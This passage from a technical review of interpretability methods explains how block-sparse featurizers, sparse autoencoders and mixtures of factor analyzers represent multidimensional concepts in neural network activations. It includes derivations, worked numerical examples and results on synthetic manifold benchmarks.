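where $A$ is the small set of concepts present and $m_i$ is a point on the manifold of concept $i$. The activation at the word "Tuesday" might be a point on the weekday circle plus points on the manifolds of a few other concepts. If every manifold is a ray starting at zero, the model reduces to the linear representation hypothesis. Bhalla and colleagues do not claim that real networks satisfy it exactly.

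An autoencoder captures a concept if one fixed group of atoms, no larger than the dimension of the concept's span, can reconstruct every point of the concept to within a chosen error. For a weekday circle, the same two signed atoms would be active every day, and only their coefficients would change. In shattering, each atom covers its own region of the concept, so a Tuesday atom switches off as a Wednesday atom switches on. In dilution, several redundant atoms are active on Tuesday, some of them stay active on Wednesday, and no small group can reconstruct the whole week.

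Bhalla and colleagues proved that an ordinary sparse autoencoder does capture a concept under these conditions:

- The dictionary contains $s$ atoms that together span exactly the concept's subspace.
- The overlap between any two atoms in the dictionary, measured by the cosine of the angle between them, is below $1/(2s-1)$. This limit is 1/3 for a circle and 1/11 for a span of six.
- The reconstruction error is small.
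- An idealised search computes the codes. It adds atoms one at a time, choosing whichever best matches the part still unexplained, and refits the coefficients after each step.

The first condition assumes that a suitable group already exists, and the second rules out tiling. For example, the 16 lines that cover a circle are 11.25° apart, so neighbours overlap by 0.98. The theorem therefore guarantees that an autoencoder with the right atoms can use them compactly, but it does not show that training will find them. It also allows negative coefficients; with only nonnegative coefficients, two atoms can represent only points in the wedge between them.

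Bhalla and colleagues tested what training finds by building synthetic activations from 48 known manifolds in 128 dimensions, summing points from four manifolds at a time. They trained TopK autoencoders with 512 atoms and k from 3 to 25 on these activations. Capture was best near k = 4. At lower k, unrelated concepts shared atoms and the manifolds shattered. At high k, the autoencoders diluted the manifolds. The four manifolds in a sum span between ten and eleven dimensions on average, so an autoencoder with k = 4 cannot fully capture all of them, and its best score must reflect partial capture. Having too few active atoms could explain the shattering but not the dilution. One likely cause of the dilution is that TopK activates k atoms even when fewer would do.

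Bhalla and colleagues compared five kinds of sparse autoencoder on Llama-3.1-8B, including TopK and one with an L1 penalty. They selected atoms one at a time to reconstruct each concept and found that, on average, the reconstruction kept improving well after the number of atoms exceeded the dimension of the concept's span. This dilution occurred with budgets of 64 or more, where the covering bound does not directly apply to these concepts. The L1 argument applies to only one of the five designs. The theory therefore explains fragmentation under particular conditions, but not yet in the autoencoders researchers commonly use.

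Some of this apparent fragmentation may be meaningful. When the concept was the year, most of the autoencoders learned some atoms for the decade and others for the final digit, which were active once every ten years. Both are real properties of a year, but the definition of capture counts any group larger than the span as a failure.

### Grouping atoms after training

If an autoencoder has split a concept across many atoms, researchers can try to regroup them. Engels and colleagues grouped atoms that point in similar directions, which was enough to find the weekday circle. Bhalla and colleagues point out that this method can miss groups, because two atoms that capture a plane may be perpendicular, and atoms that tile distant parts of a curve may point in very different directions.

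Counting how often atoms are active together has other drawbacks. Some atoms are active almost everywhere, and separate concepts often occur in the same text. Bhalla and colleagues therefore used the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. Let $u_i$ be +1 if atom $i$ is active and −1 if it is not. The model gives each pattern of activity a probability

$$p(u) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij} u_i u_j + \sum_i h_i u_i\Big).$$

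$h_i$ accounts for how often atom $i$ is active overall. The coupling $J_{ij}$ measures the direct link between atoms $i$ and $j$ after accounting for all the others. Atoms that capture a concept together have positive couplings, while atoms that shatter it have negative ones, since one is active only when the other is not. Dilution produces a mixture of the two. The method therefore groups atoms by the strength of their couplings, regardless of sign, and then checks whether a few principal components describe each group's codes.

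This method found groups for temperature, colours and political bias in an autoencoder for Llama-3.1-8B without using labels. It also found a group nobody had been looking for, which represents the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements. A comparison tested five similarity measures on known concepts. The Ising couplings separated the concepts best, along with a simpler measure, the probability that one atom is active given that another is. Similarity of direction failed to separate them. The comparison used only three atoms for each of three concepts, so it is weak evidence about which measure works best in general.

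Bhalla and colleagues call this kind of grouping "a workaround, not a solution". An atom that serves several concepts blurs the couplings, and under dilution the couplings have mixed signs and do not form clear clusters. They found trained autoencoders in this diluted state, so the method is least reliable on the models researchers most need it for. Building the groups into the featurizer avoids this step if training finds the right groups.

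### Deriving the block penalty

Fel and colleagues start from the same additive mixture and also assume that each manifold fits in a $b$-dimensional subspace. An activation is then $x = \sum_g z_g D_g$ plus noise, where each block $D_g$ contains $b$ perpendicular unit vectors. They ask which codes $z_g$ are most probable given $x$ when the blocks are known.

The answer depends on what one expects before seeing $x$. The theory assumes that each block is active with probability $p$, and that an active block's code is equally likely to lie anywhere in a $b$-dimensional ball of radius $R$ and volume $V$. Let $n$ be the number of active blocks.

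1. If the noise is Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction, the log-probability of $x$ given the codes is $-\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2/(2\sigma^2)$ plus a constant.
2. Each inactive block adds $\log(1-p)$ to the log-probability of the codes, and each active one adds $\log p - \log V$. The total is a constant minus $n\log\frac{(1-p)V}{p}$.
3. Adding the two results, reversing the sign and multiplying by $\sigma^2$ turns the most probable code into the one that minimises

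$$\tfrac12\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda n, \qquad \lambda = \sigma^2\log\frac{(1-p)V}{p}.$$

Every active block adds $\lambda$ to the objective, wherever its code lies in the ball. If a block is perpendicular to the other active blocks, including it lowers the first term by half its squared norm, so including it lowers the objective overall when its norm exceeds $\sqrt{2\lambda}$. Practical block-sparse featurizers approximate this rule, for instance by keeping the k blocks with the largest norms.

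The same derivation with $b = 1$ gives the corresponding rule for single atoms, so the derivation is not evidence that networks use blocks. It shows which penalty is appropriate if they do.

The penalty must depend only on the norm of a block's code. As in the weekday example, rotating a block's directions changes the code but not the reconstruction, so a penalty that changed under rotation would give different values for two descriptions of the same point. Rotation can turn a code into any other code with the same norm, so all of these codes must have the same penalty. The L1 penalty, however, changes under rotation. It is $\lambda$ for a code of (1, 0), but a 45° rotation turns the code into (0.71, 0.71) and raises the penalty to $1.41\lambda$, which is the difference that made the diagonal atom worthwhile.

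The number of active blocks and the sum of the block norms are both penalties that pass the test. Fel and colleagues derive the second, known as the group lasso, by assuming that long codes are exponentially less likely than short ones. The argument assumes that no directions within a block are special. If a network used separate axes for the hue and lightness of a colour, for example, those axes would matter and a rotation would hide them.

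### Does the threshold rise with block size?

Fel and colleagues state that $\lambda$ grows with $b$, so that a concept gets more dimensions only if they improve the reconstruction enough. Their reason is that the volume of a ball scales as $R^b$. The full formula is

$$V = \frac{\pi^{b/2}}{\Gamma(b/2+1)}\,R^b,$$

where $\Gamma$ extends the factorial to fractions, and the factor in front of $R^b$ eventually shrinks very fast. For $R = 1$, the volume is 2 at $b = 1$, peaks at 5.26 at $b = 5$ and falls to 0.24 at $b = 16$, so the threshold would fall too. For larger balls the claim holds over a wider range. If $R$ is above about 1.62, every step up to $b = 16$ raises the threshold.

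That condition probably holds in their experiments. They scale activations to a typical norm of $\sqrt{d}$, which is about 28 for their vision model with d = 768. If 32 perpendicular blocks contributed equally, each would have a norm of about 4.9.

Step 2 also has a more basic problem. It compares the probability that a block is off with a probability density for its code when it is on, and the density depends on the unit of measurement. Measuring the same codes in a unit ten times as large divides $V$ by $10^b$, which changes the rule. Averaging over all the codes an active block might have, instead of taking the single best one, removes this dependence. For codes well inside the ball, $V$ is then replaced by $V/(2\pi\sigma^2)^{b/2}$, and the threshold rises with $b$ as long as $R$ exceeds roughly $\sigma\sqrt{b}$, the typical length of the noise within a block. The claim is therefore right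 for concepts that stand out clearly from the noise, but the scaling of $R^b$ alone does not establish it.

It also has little effect on a featurizer that gives all blocks the same $b$ and always keeps $k$ of them. Such a featurizer has no $\lambda$, so a larger $b$ is not penalized.

### What the derivation assumes

The result depends on several assumptions about the activations:

- Concepts combine by addition, only a few are present at once, and the noise is Gaussian and equally strong in all directions.
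- Every concept fits in a subspace of the same known dimension $b$.
- Concepts occur independently and with equal probability. Real concepts often occur together, as days and months do, and some are far more common than others.
- An active code is equally likely to lie anywhere in a ball. The codes of a circle lie on a thin ring instead, so the derivation describes solid subspaces better than it describes manifolds.
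- The blocks are already known. The derivation concerns the choice of codes and does not explain how training would find the right $D_g$.

Finding the exact minimum is also computationally intractable in general, which is why practical featurizers rely on approximations.

### Recovering one isolated concept

Dalili and Mahdavi study how training might find the right block in a much simpler setting, with a single concept whose points evenly cover a sphere of radius $t$ in $s$ dimensions. Only one block may be active for each point, and the block size $b$ is at least $s$. The loss penalizes each block's map from input to reconstruction by $\mu$ times its nuclear norm, which is the sum of the factors by which the map stretches its main directions. They prove that if $\mu$ is positive and below $t^2/s$, every solution that minimizes the loss sends almost all points to the same block, and that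 this block's map spans exactly the concept's subspace.

The proof depends on the penalty, because without it two blocks could divide the sphere between them and reconstruct it as well as one block. But even a small patch of the sphere spans all $s$ dimensions, so each block would need a complete map, and the total penalty would be higher than for one block. The penalty also shrinks reconstructions slightly, by a fraction $\mu s/(2t^2)$.

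The L1 and block theorems differ in how they enforce sparsity as well as in the units they use, which makes the contrast between them less direct. A TopK autoencoder with k = $s$ can use as many coordinates as the concept needs, and $s$ signed atoms would reconstruct the sphere exactly. Under the block theorem, the compact solution is the only optimal one, whereas the TopK loss does not rule out fragmented solutions that reconstruct equally well.

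The theorem also covers only one isolated concept. When an activation is a sum of several concepts, the encoder has to select the right blocks, and Dalili and Mahdavi leave this case open. They cite an older result from signal processing, which guarantees that a search algorithm given the blocks will select the right ones if the largest overlap between directions in different blocks is small enough. With ten active blocks, the limit is about 0.05. In one of their featurizers for GPT-2, which activates ten blocks per token, the median overlap between pairs of frequently used blocks was 0.13. The guarantee therefore does not apply to this featurizer, even when the blocks are known, although selection may still work because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

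## How block-sparse featurizers are built, trained and read

The theory treats the blocks as known, but a practical featurizer has to learn them from activations and choose among them in one fast pass. Most of the techniques for doing this come from older work.

Independent subspace analysis, which Hyvärinen and Hoyer published in 2000, learns small groups of image filters from photographs and measures each group's response by the sum of its squared outputs. Such a group responds to an edge of a given orientation even if the edge shifts slightly, as complex cells in the visual cortex do. Yuan and Lin's group lasso (2006) is a regression method that penalizes the Euclidean norm of each group's coefficients, so that a whole group either enters the model or drops out. In 2009, Eldar and Bölcskei studied when an algorithm can recover a signal built from a few blocks of a known dictionary.

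Block-sparse featurizers combine learned subspaces with selection by group. Fel and colleagues point out that the models of vision discard an input's position within a subspace, whereas a featurizer keeps that position because it describes how one instance of a concept differs from another.

### One forward pass

The three designs by Fel and colleagues process an activation $x$ in the same four steps.

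1. Scale: multiply all activations by one constant, chosen so that their typical length is $\sqrt{d}$.
2. Encode: apply a linear map that gives each block a provisional code $a_g$ of b numbers.
3. Select: turn the provisional codes into final codes $z_g$, most of which are zero.
4. Decode: compute $\hat{x} = \sum_g z_g D_g$. This is the earlier decoding formula without the offset $c$.

In a small example of the selection step, the activation is (3, 4, 4.5, 0.5) and there are two blocks with b = 2, one for the first two axes and one for the last two. Without scaling, the provisional codes are (3, 4) and (4.5, 0.5). The final codes depend on the selection rule.

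| Rule | Block 1 | Block 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | (3, 4) | (4.5, 0.5) |
| Keep the block with the largest norm | (3, 4) | (0, 0) |
| Keep the two largest coordinates | (0, 4) | (4.5, 0) |
| Shorten each block's code by 1 | (2.4, 3.2) | (3.51, 0.39) |
| Shrink each coordinate by 1 | (2, 3) | (3.5, 0) |

The two blocks have norms 5 and 4.53, so the block rule with k = 1 keeps all of (3, 4) and drops the other block. An ordinary sparse autoencoder with two active atoms would instead keep the two largest coordinates, one from each block.

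The block rule has the larger error here, because it leaves out $4.5^2 + 0.5^2 = 20.5$, while the coordinate rule leaves out $3^2 + 0.5^2 = 9.25$. When all directions are perpendicular, choosing coordinates freely never gives a larger error than choosing whole blocks with the same number of coordinates. But the block rule preserves the position within the block it keeps. The code (3, 4) lies at an angle of 53° in its plane, and the coordinate rule turns it into (0, 4), at 90°. On the idealised weekday circle, this 37° error would be most of the 51° step from one day to the next.

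### The three designs

The simplest design is the Vanilla BSF, whose code is

$$z = \Pi_k(xW + e).$$

The encoder $W$ is a learned matrix, $e$ is a learned offset, and $\Pi_k$ keeps the $k$ blocks with the largest norms and sets the rest to zero. The decoder directions $D_g$ are also learned and are separate from $W$.

This freedom means that doubling a block's codes and halving the lengths of its directions moves the block up the ranking used for selection without changing the reconstruction. Fel and colleagues therefore require the squared lengths of a block's directions to sum to at most 1. Because this is only an upper limit, a block can still have short directions and large codes. The directions within a block can also differ in length. If a block has two directions, with lengths 0.9 and 0.1, the codes (1, 0) and (0, 1) have the same norm, but the first contributes nine times as much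 to the reconstruction.

The Grassmannian BSF removes this ambiguity. Its name comes from the mathematical space whose points are subspaces. The directions in each block are perpendicular and have length 1, and the encoder reuses them:

$$z = \Pi_k(\gamma\, x D^\top), \qquad D_g D_g^\top = I.$$

$D$ is the stack of all the blocks, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\gamma$ is a single learned positive number. Before selection, a block's contribution $z_g D_g$ is $\gamma$ times the projection of $x$ onto the block's subspace, and the block norm equals the length of this contribution, so the rule keeps the k subspaces closest in angle to the activation. Since $\gamma$ is the same for every block, it changes the size of the reconstruction but not which blocks are selected. Fel and colleagues initialize $\gamma$ so that the reconstruction of an average activation has the right size.

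Gradient steps gradually pull the directions in a block away from right angles. A QR decomposition restores the right angles. It rescales the first direction to length 1, then takes each later direction in turn, removes whatever lies along the earlier ones, and rescales the remainder to length 1. Fel and colleagues found that the blocks drift slowly enough to need this correction only every 20 steps.

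Using the same directions for encoding and decoding halves the number of weights. With d = 768, G = 4,096 and b = 3, the Grassmannian design has about 9.4 million weights and the Vanilla design about 18.9 million. But sharing directions causes false readings when blocks overlap. For example, suppose b = 1, two concepts have directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and an activation contains only the first concept, at strength 1. The shared encoder gives readings of 1 and 0.6, although the second concept is absent. A separate encoder could read the second concept along (0, 1.25), which gives 0 for this activation and 1 for the second concept at strength 1. No linear encoder can cancel every overlap among thousands of blocks, but a separate one can reduce those that matter most.

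The Group Lasso BSF has the same free encoder as the Vanilla design but no fixed k. It shortens each provisional code $a_g$ by a learned threshold $\theta_g$:

$$z_g = \max\left(1 - \frac{\theta_g}{\lVert a_g\rVert},\, 0\right) a_g.$$

A threshold of 1 multiplies the code (3, 4) by $1 - 1/5 = 0.8$, giving (2.4, 3.2). The norm falls from 5 to 4, but the angle stays at 53°. The code (4.5, 0.5) also stays nonzero, and its norm falls from 4.53 to 3.53. Any block with a norm below 1 becomes zero. Shrinking each coordinate separately would instead turn (3, 4) into (2, 3), at 56°, and (4.5, 0.5) into (3.5, 0), which lies on an axis.

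The formula gives the $z_g$ that exactly minimizes $\tfrac12\lVert a_g - z_g\rVert^2 + \theta_g\lVert z_g\rVert$. For (3, 4) with $\theta_g = 1$, the objective for a code of length $r$ in the same direction is $\tfrac12(5-r)^2 + r$, which is smallest at $r = 4$. Training also adds the penalty $\lambda\sum_g\lVert z_g\rVert$, the group lasso from the theory. Fel and colleagues apply this penalty only while the number of active blocks is above a target, which they found gives better control than adjusting $\lambda$ alone. They describe this as a practical device and leave a more principled method for later work.

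### Keeping blocks in use

A block outside the top k has no effect on the reconstruction, so it gets no gradient from the reconstruction error. A badly initialized block can therefore stay unused, or "dead", throughout training. In the Vanilla design, Fel and colleagues initialize the encoder as a scaled copy of the decoder so that block norms have a reasonable size from the first step. They found that this prevents most dead blocks.

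They also use an auxiliary loss, adapted from Gao and colleagues' work on sparse autoencoders. It trains the k blocks ranked just below the selected ones to reconstruct the remainder, $x - \hat{x}$, left by the selected blocks. Their squared error enters the total loss with weight 1/k. This helps the next k blocks improve, but it doesn't train blocks that rank far below them. With G = 4,096 and k = 8, each activation trains at most 16 blocks.

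Dalili and Mahdavi direct their auxiliary loss at the dead parts of the featurizer instead. In their GPT-2 experiments, the loss trains up to 384 coordinates that have been inactive on every token in the previous 100 training steps to reconstruct the remainder. It selects coordinates individually rather than by block, so it may train only some of a dead block's directions on a given token.

A featurizer for the language model Qwen3-8B shows how severe the problem can become. According to its model card, *bsf_070926* (2026), it has 4,096 blocks with b = 64 and k = 16, and it was trained only to minimize reconstruction error. At the end of training, only 362 blocks were live, and about eight of these were active almost everywhere and carried roughly half the energy. The featurizer still explained 86.5% of the variance in held-out activations, so R² alone would not have revealed the problem.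 This is a single run with unusually large blocks, and the card does not separate the effect of block size from that of the missing auxiliary loss.

A later version, *bsf_071226*, has half as many blocks and adds an adjustable bonus to each block's norm before ranking the blocks. Training raises the bonus for blocks active on fewer than one token in 10,000 and lowers it for blocks active on more than half. The bonuses remain in place after training. This makes the norms harder to interpret, because a block with a high bonus can outrank one with a larger norm.

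The rest of the training is conventional. Fel and colleagues used the Adam optimizer, batches of 8,192 activations and three passes through the data. Their main experiments used DINOv3, a vision model trained on unlabeled images, and covered 96 combinations of b, G and k for each of the three designs. For a large language model, producing the activations can take much longer than training the featurizer. Dalili and Mahdavi found that a full pass through Mistral-7B took about 25 times as long as the corresponding training step of their featurizer.

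### Negative codes and arbitrary axes

Many sparse autoencoders pass their codes through a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. This is reasonable for a single direction if a concept is either absent or present to some degree, but in a block it would exclude most of the subspace. With two perpendicular directions, nonnegative codes reach only a quarter of the plane. On the weekday circle with Monday at (1, 0), that quarter contains only Monday and Tuesday. With three perpendicular directions, the codes reach an eighth of the space, and with 16 they reach 1 part in 65,536.

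A ReLU would also give special status to the axes, since rotating them would move the reachable quarter of the plane. The three BSF designs avoid this by allowing negative codes and selecting or shrinking a block only according to its norm, which rotation leaves unchanged. For example, turning the axes by 53° can change the code (3, 4) into (5, 0), but the norm is still 5. A researcher who looks for inputs with a high value on "coordinate 2 of block 17" is therefore examining an axis whose direction is an accident of training. Fel and colleagues report that removing the ReLU mattered in every version they tried.

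Signed codes also affect comparisons with sparse autoencoders. Fel and colleagues use a BSF with b = 1 as their sparse autoencoder baseline, so its atoms can have negative coefficients too. One atom can represent two opposite concepts, whereas an autoencoder with a ReLU needs two. The baseline differs from the other BSFs only in b, but it is unlike the sparse autoencoders that most researchers use.

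### The two readings of a block

The first quantity to read from a block is its norm $\lVert z_g\rVert$, which corresponds to the strength of an ordinary atom. In a vision model, each image patch has its own norm, so researchers can display the norms as a heat map of where the concept appears.

The second reading is the position within the block, and it needs better axes than the arbitrary ones that training happens to produce. Fel and colleagues collect the contributions $m_g = z_g D_g$ from all the inputs on which a block is active and find their principal components. If the rows of $V_g$ are these components, the coordinates for one input are

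$$u_g = z_g D_g V_g^\top.$$

The coordinates are ordered by how much the contributions vary along them, starting with the largest variation. Fel and colleagues show the first three on an image as amounts of red, green and blue. In one DINOv3 block that is active on arches, the colour changes from red at the foot of an arch to green across the top, in both viaducts and church arcades. The norm alone would show only that the patches belong to an arch.

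They also generate images for chosen points in a block by adjusting each image until its activation lines up with its point. In one block, moving through the cloud of points changed the image smoothly from cabbage leaves to cauliflower florets. Photographs whose patches fell in the same regions showed the same vegetables, which makes it less likely that the synthetic images were misread.

Principal components make a block easier to inspect, but they don't necessarily correspond to meaningful properties. When points evenly fill a circle, they vary equally in every direction of the plane, so the choice of principal axes is arbitrary. Dalili and Mahdavi acknowledge more generally that learning a subspace doesn't supply an interpretable coordinate system for it, and that their own interpretations often rely on manual inspection.

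The main component also depends on whether the analysis first subtracts the average. If a block's contributions are (5, −1), (5, 0) and (5, 1), subtracting the average makes the main component the second axis, which separates the three points. Otherwise it is the first axis, along which they are identical. The formula that Fel and colleagues give does not subtract the average, so when a concept lies far from zero, the first coordinate may largely repeat the norm.

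The norm is a good measure of presence only if the concept manifold stays away from zero, as the weekday circle does. Suppose a temperature concept runs along a line from −1 for cold to 1 for hot, with lukewarm at 0. Lukewarm's norm is zero, the same as if temperature were absent, so a rule that keeps the largest norms will tend to drop it. Hot and cold also have the same norm, so only the position along the line can distinguish them.

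In designs without perpendicular unit directions, a long code may make only a small contribution, as in the example with lengths of 0.9 and 0.1. For several of their tests, Dalili and Mahdavi therefore measure a block by the length of its decoded contribution instead of its code, because the contribution's length does not depend on which coordinates the block uses.

### SASA and SMixAE

Dalili and Mahdavi's design, the Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoder (SASA), is close to the Vanilla BSF. It has a separate linear encoder and decoder and keeps the k blocks with the largest code norms. The main difference is in the training objective, which aims to let blocks of the same nominal size use different numbers of dimensions. If $E_g$ is the encoder of block $g$, the objective is the average reconstruction error plus

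$$\mu\sum_g \lVert E_g D_g\rVert_*.$$

The matrix $E_g D_g$ maps an activation to the block's contribution. The nuclear norm from the recovery theorem, $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$, is the sum of the map's stretching factors (its singular values).

A calculation for one block on its own shows how this can remove unneeded dimensions. Let $v$ be the average squared size of the concept along one direction and $\sigma$ the factor by which the block reproduces it, so that $\sigma = 1$ is exact. The part of the objective that depends on $\sigma$ is

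$$v(1-\sigma)^2 + \mu\sigma.$$

It is smallest at $\sigma = 1 - \mu/(2v)$, or at $\sigma = 0$ if $v$ is below $\mu/2$. With $\mu = 0.2$, the block reproduces a direction with $v = 1$ at 90% of its size and drops a direction with $v = 0.05$. A concept with two strong directions can therefore use just two of a block's six dimensions.

The same calculation suggests that the penalty's effect depends on how common a concept is as well as on its dimension, which is a drawback for rare concepts. The reconstruction error is averaged over all activations, including those on which the block is off, but the penalty is the same however rarely the block is active. If a direction has a squared size of 1 on the relevant inputs and those inputs make up one in twenty, then $v = 0.05$ and the block would lose that direction.

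In a test on synthetic data with known subspaces, the penalty only partly adjusted the blocks' dimensions to those of the features. Blocks matched to one-dimensional features used 7.1 effective dimensions without the penalty and 4.2 with it. Blocks matched to eight-dimensional features still used 7.9 with the penalty.

For Mistral-7B, Dalili and Mahdavi train SASA by selecting blocks across a whole batch of tokens, so some tokens can have more active blocks than others. When the trained featurizer processes new text, it instead activates the blocks whose norm exceeds a fixed threshold. This suits text in which some tokens involve more concepts than others, whereas a fixed k gives every token the same number of blocks.

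SMixAE, which Francel introduced in 2026 to search for manifolds in language models, has a less direct encoder. According to Fel and colleagues, it first computes a large set of values using a linear map and a LeakyReLU, which shrinks negative numbers instead of setting them to zero. It divides these values among many "experts", each of which compresses its share into b numbers. It then selects experts across the batch by the norm of their b numbers, and decodes each selected expert's numbers through that expert's own matrix and then a shared matrix.

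Like a BSF, SMixAE sums the contributions of several small units. Its encoder can transform activations nonlinearly before selection, which might help if a linear map cannot separate the concepts. But the LeakyReLU treats positive and negative values differently, which has no justification if activations are an additive mixture of subspaces. Fel and colleagues made SMixAE more like a BSF by removing the LeakyReLU and selecting experts separately for each activation.

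### Mixtures of factor analyzers

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, also describe activations with small subspaces, but they assume that each activation comes from one region of the space instead of being a sum of several concepts. Their method, a mixture of factor analyzers, is a statistical model from the 1990s. To generate an activation, it picks a region $r$ with probability $\pi_r$ and computes

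$$x = \mu_r + z_r W_r + \text{noise}.$$

Here $\mu_r$ is the centre of the region, $W_r$ contains the main directions of variation around it, and $z_r$ is a list of random coordinates. The noise is independent for each entry of the activation and can be larger in some than in others. As with a block, rotating the directions in $W_r$ changes nothing observable, so only the subspace they span has meaning.

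Given an activation, Bayes' theorem yields the probability that each region produced it:

$$R_r(x) = \frac{\pi_r\, p(x \mid r)}{\sum_j \pi_j\, p(x \mid j)}.$$

These probabilities, called responsibilities, add up to 1. The reconstruction is the average of the individual regions' reconstructions, weighted by their responsibilities.

The activation (3, 4, 4.5, 0.5) from the earlier example shows the difference between averaging and adding. Suppose one region reproduces the part (3, 4, 0, 0) and another the part (0, 0, 4.5, 0.5). A BSF with k = 2 adds these parts and recovers the activation exactly. With equal responsibilities, the mixture averages them and gives (1.5, 2, 2.25, 0.25), half the activation. Changing the responsibilities doesn't fix this, because raising one lowers the other. The mixture needs another region that covers both concepts at once.

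Covering combinations this way can take very many regions. If there are 100 concepts and each activation contains four of them, a BSF needs 100 blocks, while a mixture with one region per combination needs about 3.9 million. A real mixture can use fewer, broader regions and represent finer differences with directions within each region, but those directions then describe variation in the whole activation rather than in one concept.

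Shafran and colleagues trained mixtures with about 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. Each region had ten directions. They set the initial centres by running K-means, a standard clustering method, on a sample of 4 million activations. They then adjusted the centres, directions, noise and region probabilities together, training on 100 million activations to make the observed activations as probable as possible.

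Some regions were narrow, such as one for the word "National" whose directions distinguished different uses of the word. Others were broad, such as one for films whose directions separated genres. With more regions, Gemma's became mostly narrow, while Llama's remained mostly broad even with 32,000. A language model assigned these labels, and Shafran and colleagues checked its labels against those of human annotators. They also found that neighbouring regions often share a theme. Emotions, for example, are spread over several regions. Mixtures can therefore also tile a concept, using small subspaces instead of the single directions that a sparse autoencoder uses.

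The mixture has one advantage over blocks, which is that each region has its own centre, whereas a block's subspace always passes through zero. If a weekday circle is not centred at zero, a region can represent it with a centre and two directions, but a BSF may need a third direction for the offset, or a second block that is active whenever a day appears. A mixture is a better match than a BSF when activations fall into separate clusters, but a worse one when they are sums of concepts that occur in many combinations.

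### Choosing b, G, k and a design

For one block to hold a concept, b must be at least the number of dimensions the concept spans, which is two for a circle and about six for the character-count curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku. But blocks with more dimensions than a concept needs can merge unrelated concepts, as Jerpelea and Ananthram observed with b = 3. Reconstruction quality can't be used to tell when b is too large, because in Fel and colleagues' experiments it improved with every increase in b, G or k.

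When choosing the block size b, Fel and colleagues also counted the bits needed to describe an activation, which penalizes unnecessary coordinates. For Grassmannian blocks on DINOv3, this favoured values from 2 to 4, and they used 3 in most of their later work on that model. For a study of curves in another vision model, they allowed 16 dimensions to see how many the block would use.

Larger blocks may work better for language models. Dalili and Mahdavi used b = 6 for GPT-2 and b = 8 for Mistral-7B. Reducing b from 6 to 2 in GPT-2 raised one measure of fragmentation from 23.9% to 43.4%. The measure estimates how much of a family, such as weekdays or colours, is represented by units other than its main ones. This supports b = 6 over b = 2 but doesn't show that 6 is best. Mixing block sizes would avoid having to choose a single value, but Jerpelea and Ananthram could not get training to match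 concepts to blocks of the right size.

Increasing G makes room for more concepts, including rare ones, but also makes it easier to split one concept among several blocks. In Fel and colleagues' experiments, the reconstruction advantage of blocks over single directions was largest when G was small. The gap narrowed as G grew, which they attribute to a wide dictionary being able to cover a concept with several small blocks. The best b by their bit count also fell slightly as G grew. G and b therefore have to be chosen together, and a comparison that varies b at a fixed G also changes the total number of directions, G × b.

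The natural choice for k is the number of concepts in a typical activation, but nobody knows that number for a real network. The dimension d limits how large k can usefully be. Once k × b reaches d, the active blocks may together span the whole space and could then reconstruct any activation, whether or not they match its concepts. Fel and colleagues used at most 384 active coordinates for d = 768. Dalili and Mahdavi used 120 (20 blocks of six) for GPT-2, which has the same d, and only 80 for Mistral-7B, where d is 4,096.

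Fel and colleagues regard their three designs as candidates and consider block sparsity itself more important than how it is implemented. The Grassmannian BSF is the easiest to interpret because a block's norm is the length of its contribution, and they used it for most of their work on individual concepts. The Vanilla BSF is preferable if overlap between blocks is a serious problem, because its separate encoder can learn to compensate. In the Group Lasso BSF, the number of active blocks can vary with the input, but when they gave it large blocks, it concentrated most of each block's variation in a few directions and left more of the activation unexplained.

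## Tests on synthetic data where the answer is known

The true concepts in a real network are unknown, so researchers also test featurizers on artificial activations, which they build from shapes they choose. Two groups tested block-sparse featurizers on nearly the same artificial data and reported quite different scores.

### The manifold benchmark

Fel and colleagues build each artificial activation as a sum of points from a few known shapes, as in the additive mixture of manifolds. There are 128 shapes in all. Half are line segments, which a single direction can represent. The other half are curved shapes of seven kinds:

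- Circles and flat disks span two dimensions.
- Spheres, helices, tori (doughnut surfaces), Möbius strips (bands with a half twist) and Swiss rolls (sheets rolled into a spiral) span three.

A random map places each shape in a 128-dimensional space without distorting it. The shapes' subspaces have about 237 dimensions in total, nearly twice the 128 available, so they must overlap. To make an activation, Fel and colleagues choose four shapes at random, pick a random point on each, and add the points together without noise. They centre the shapes on zero and scale them to the same typical size, because large shapes such as Swiss rolls would otherwise dominate the reconstruction error. The training set has 300,000 activations, and each shape contributes to about 9,400 of them.

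The score measures how well one block reconstructs one shape.

1. Find the block whose activity best predicts when the shape is present.
2. Take the test activations that contain the shape and decode that block alone.
3. Compute R² between the block's contribution and the shape's true contribution, then average over all shapes.

A circle varies equally along its two axes, so a block that captures only one of them scores at most 0.5, even if other blocks capture the other axis. This makes the test stricter than ordinary reconstruction. For a sparse autoencoder, Fel and colleagues replace the block with the best-fitting atoms, using as many atoms as the shape has dimensions.

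The three BSF designs scored between 0.93 and 0.97. An oracle that is given the active subspaces and fits the activation to them by least squares scored 0.99. The TopK sparse autoencoder scored 0.53, which is low given that half the shapes are segments. If it had recovered every segment perfectly, its average on the curved shapes would have been only 0.06.

SMixAE scored 0.71, and the two changes that make it more like a BSF raised this to 0.85. The mixture of factor analyzers, which averages regions instead of adding concepts, scored 0.38. Fel and colleagues then kept its learned subspaces but changed the decoding. They chose the few subspaces that best fit each activation and fitted them jointly by least squares, in some cases with a short round of further training. This raised the score to 0.88, so the mixture had learned useful subspaces but could not combine them. Fel and colleagues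 present the new decoding as a heuristic because it abandons the assumption the mixture was trained on.

### An independent test

In August 2026, Jerpelea and Ananthram tested the Grassmannian design on their own version of this data, with b = 3, G = 256 and k = 4. These settings should suit the featurizer almost perfectly, because there are two blocks per shape, each block is large enough for any shape, and k equals the number of shapes in each activation. They also made a dataset in which some shapes tend to occur together.

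They compared the BSF with a sparse autoencoder of the same size, first with the autoencoder's atoms ungrouped and then with them grouped by two methods based on their activity statistics. One method, partial correlation, measures how strongly two atoms vary together after accounting for the others. The average R² was as follows.

| Method | Independent shapes | Co-occurring shapes |
|---|---|---|
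| Sparse autoencoder, ungrouped atoms | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Atoms grouped by ValuePCA | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Atoms grouped by partial correlation | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Block-sparse featurizer | 0.77 | 0.77 |

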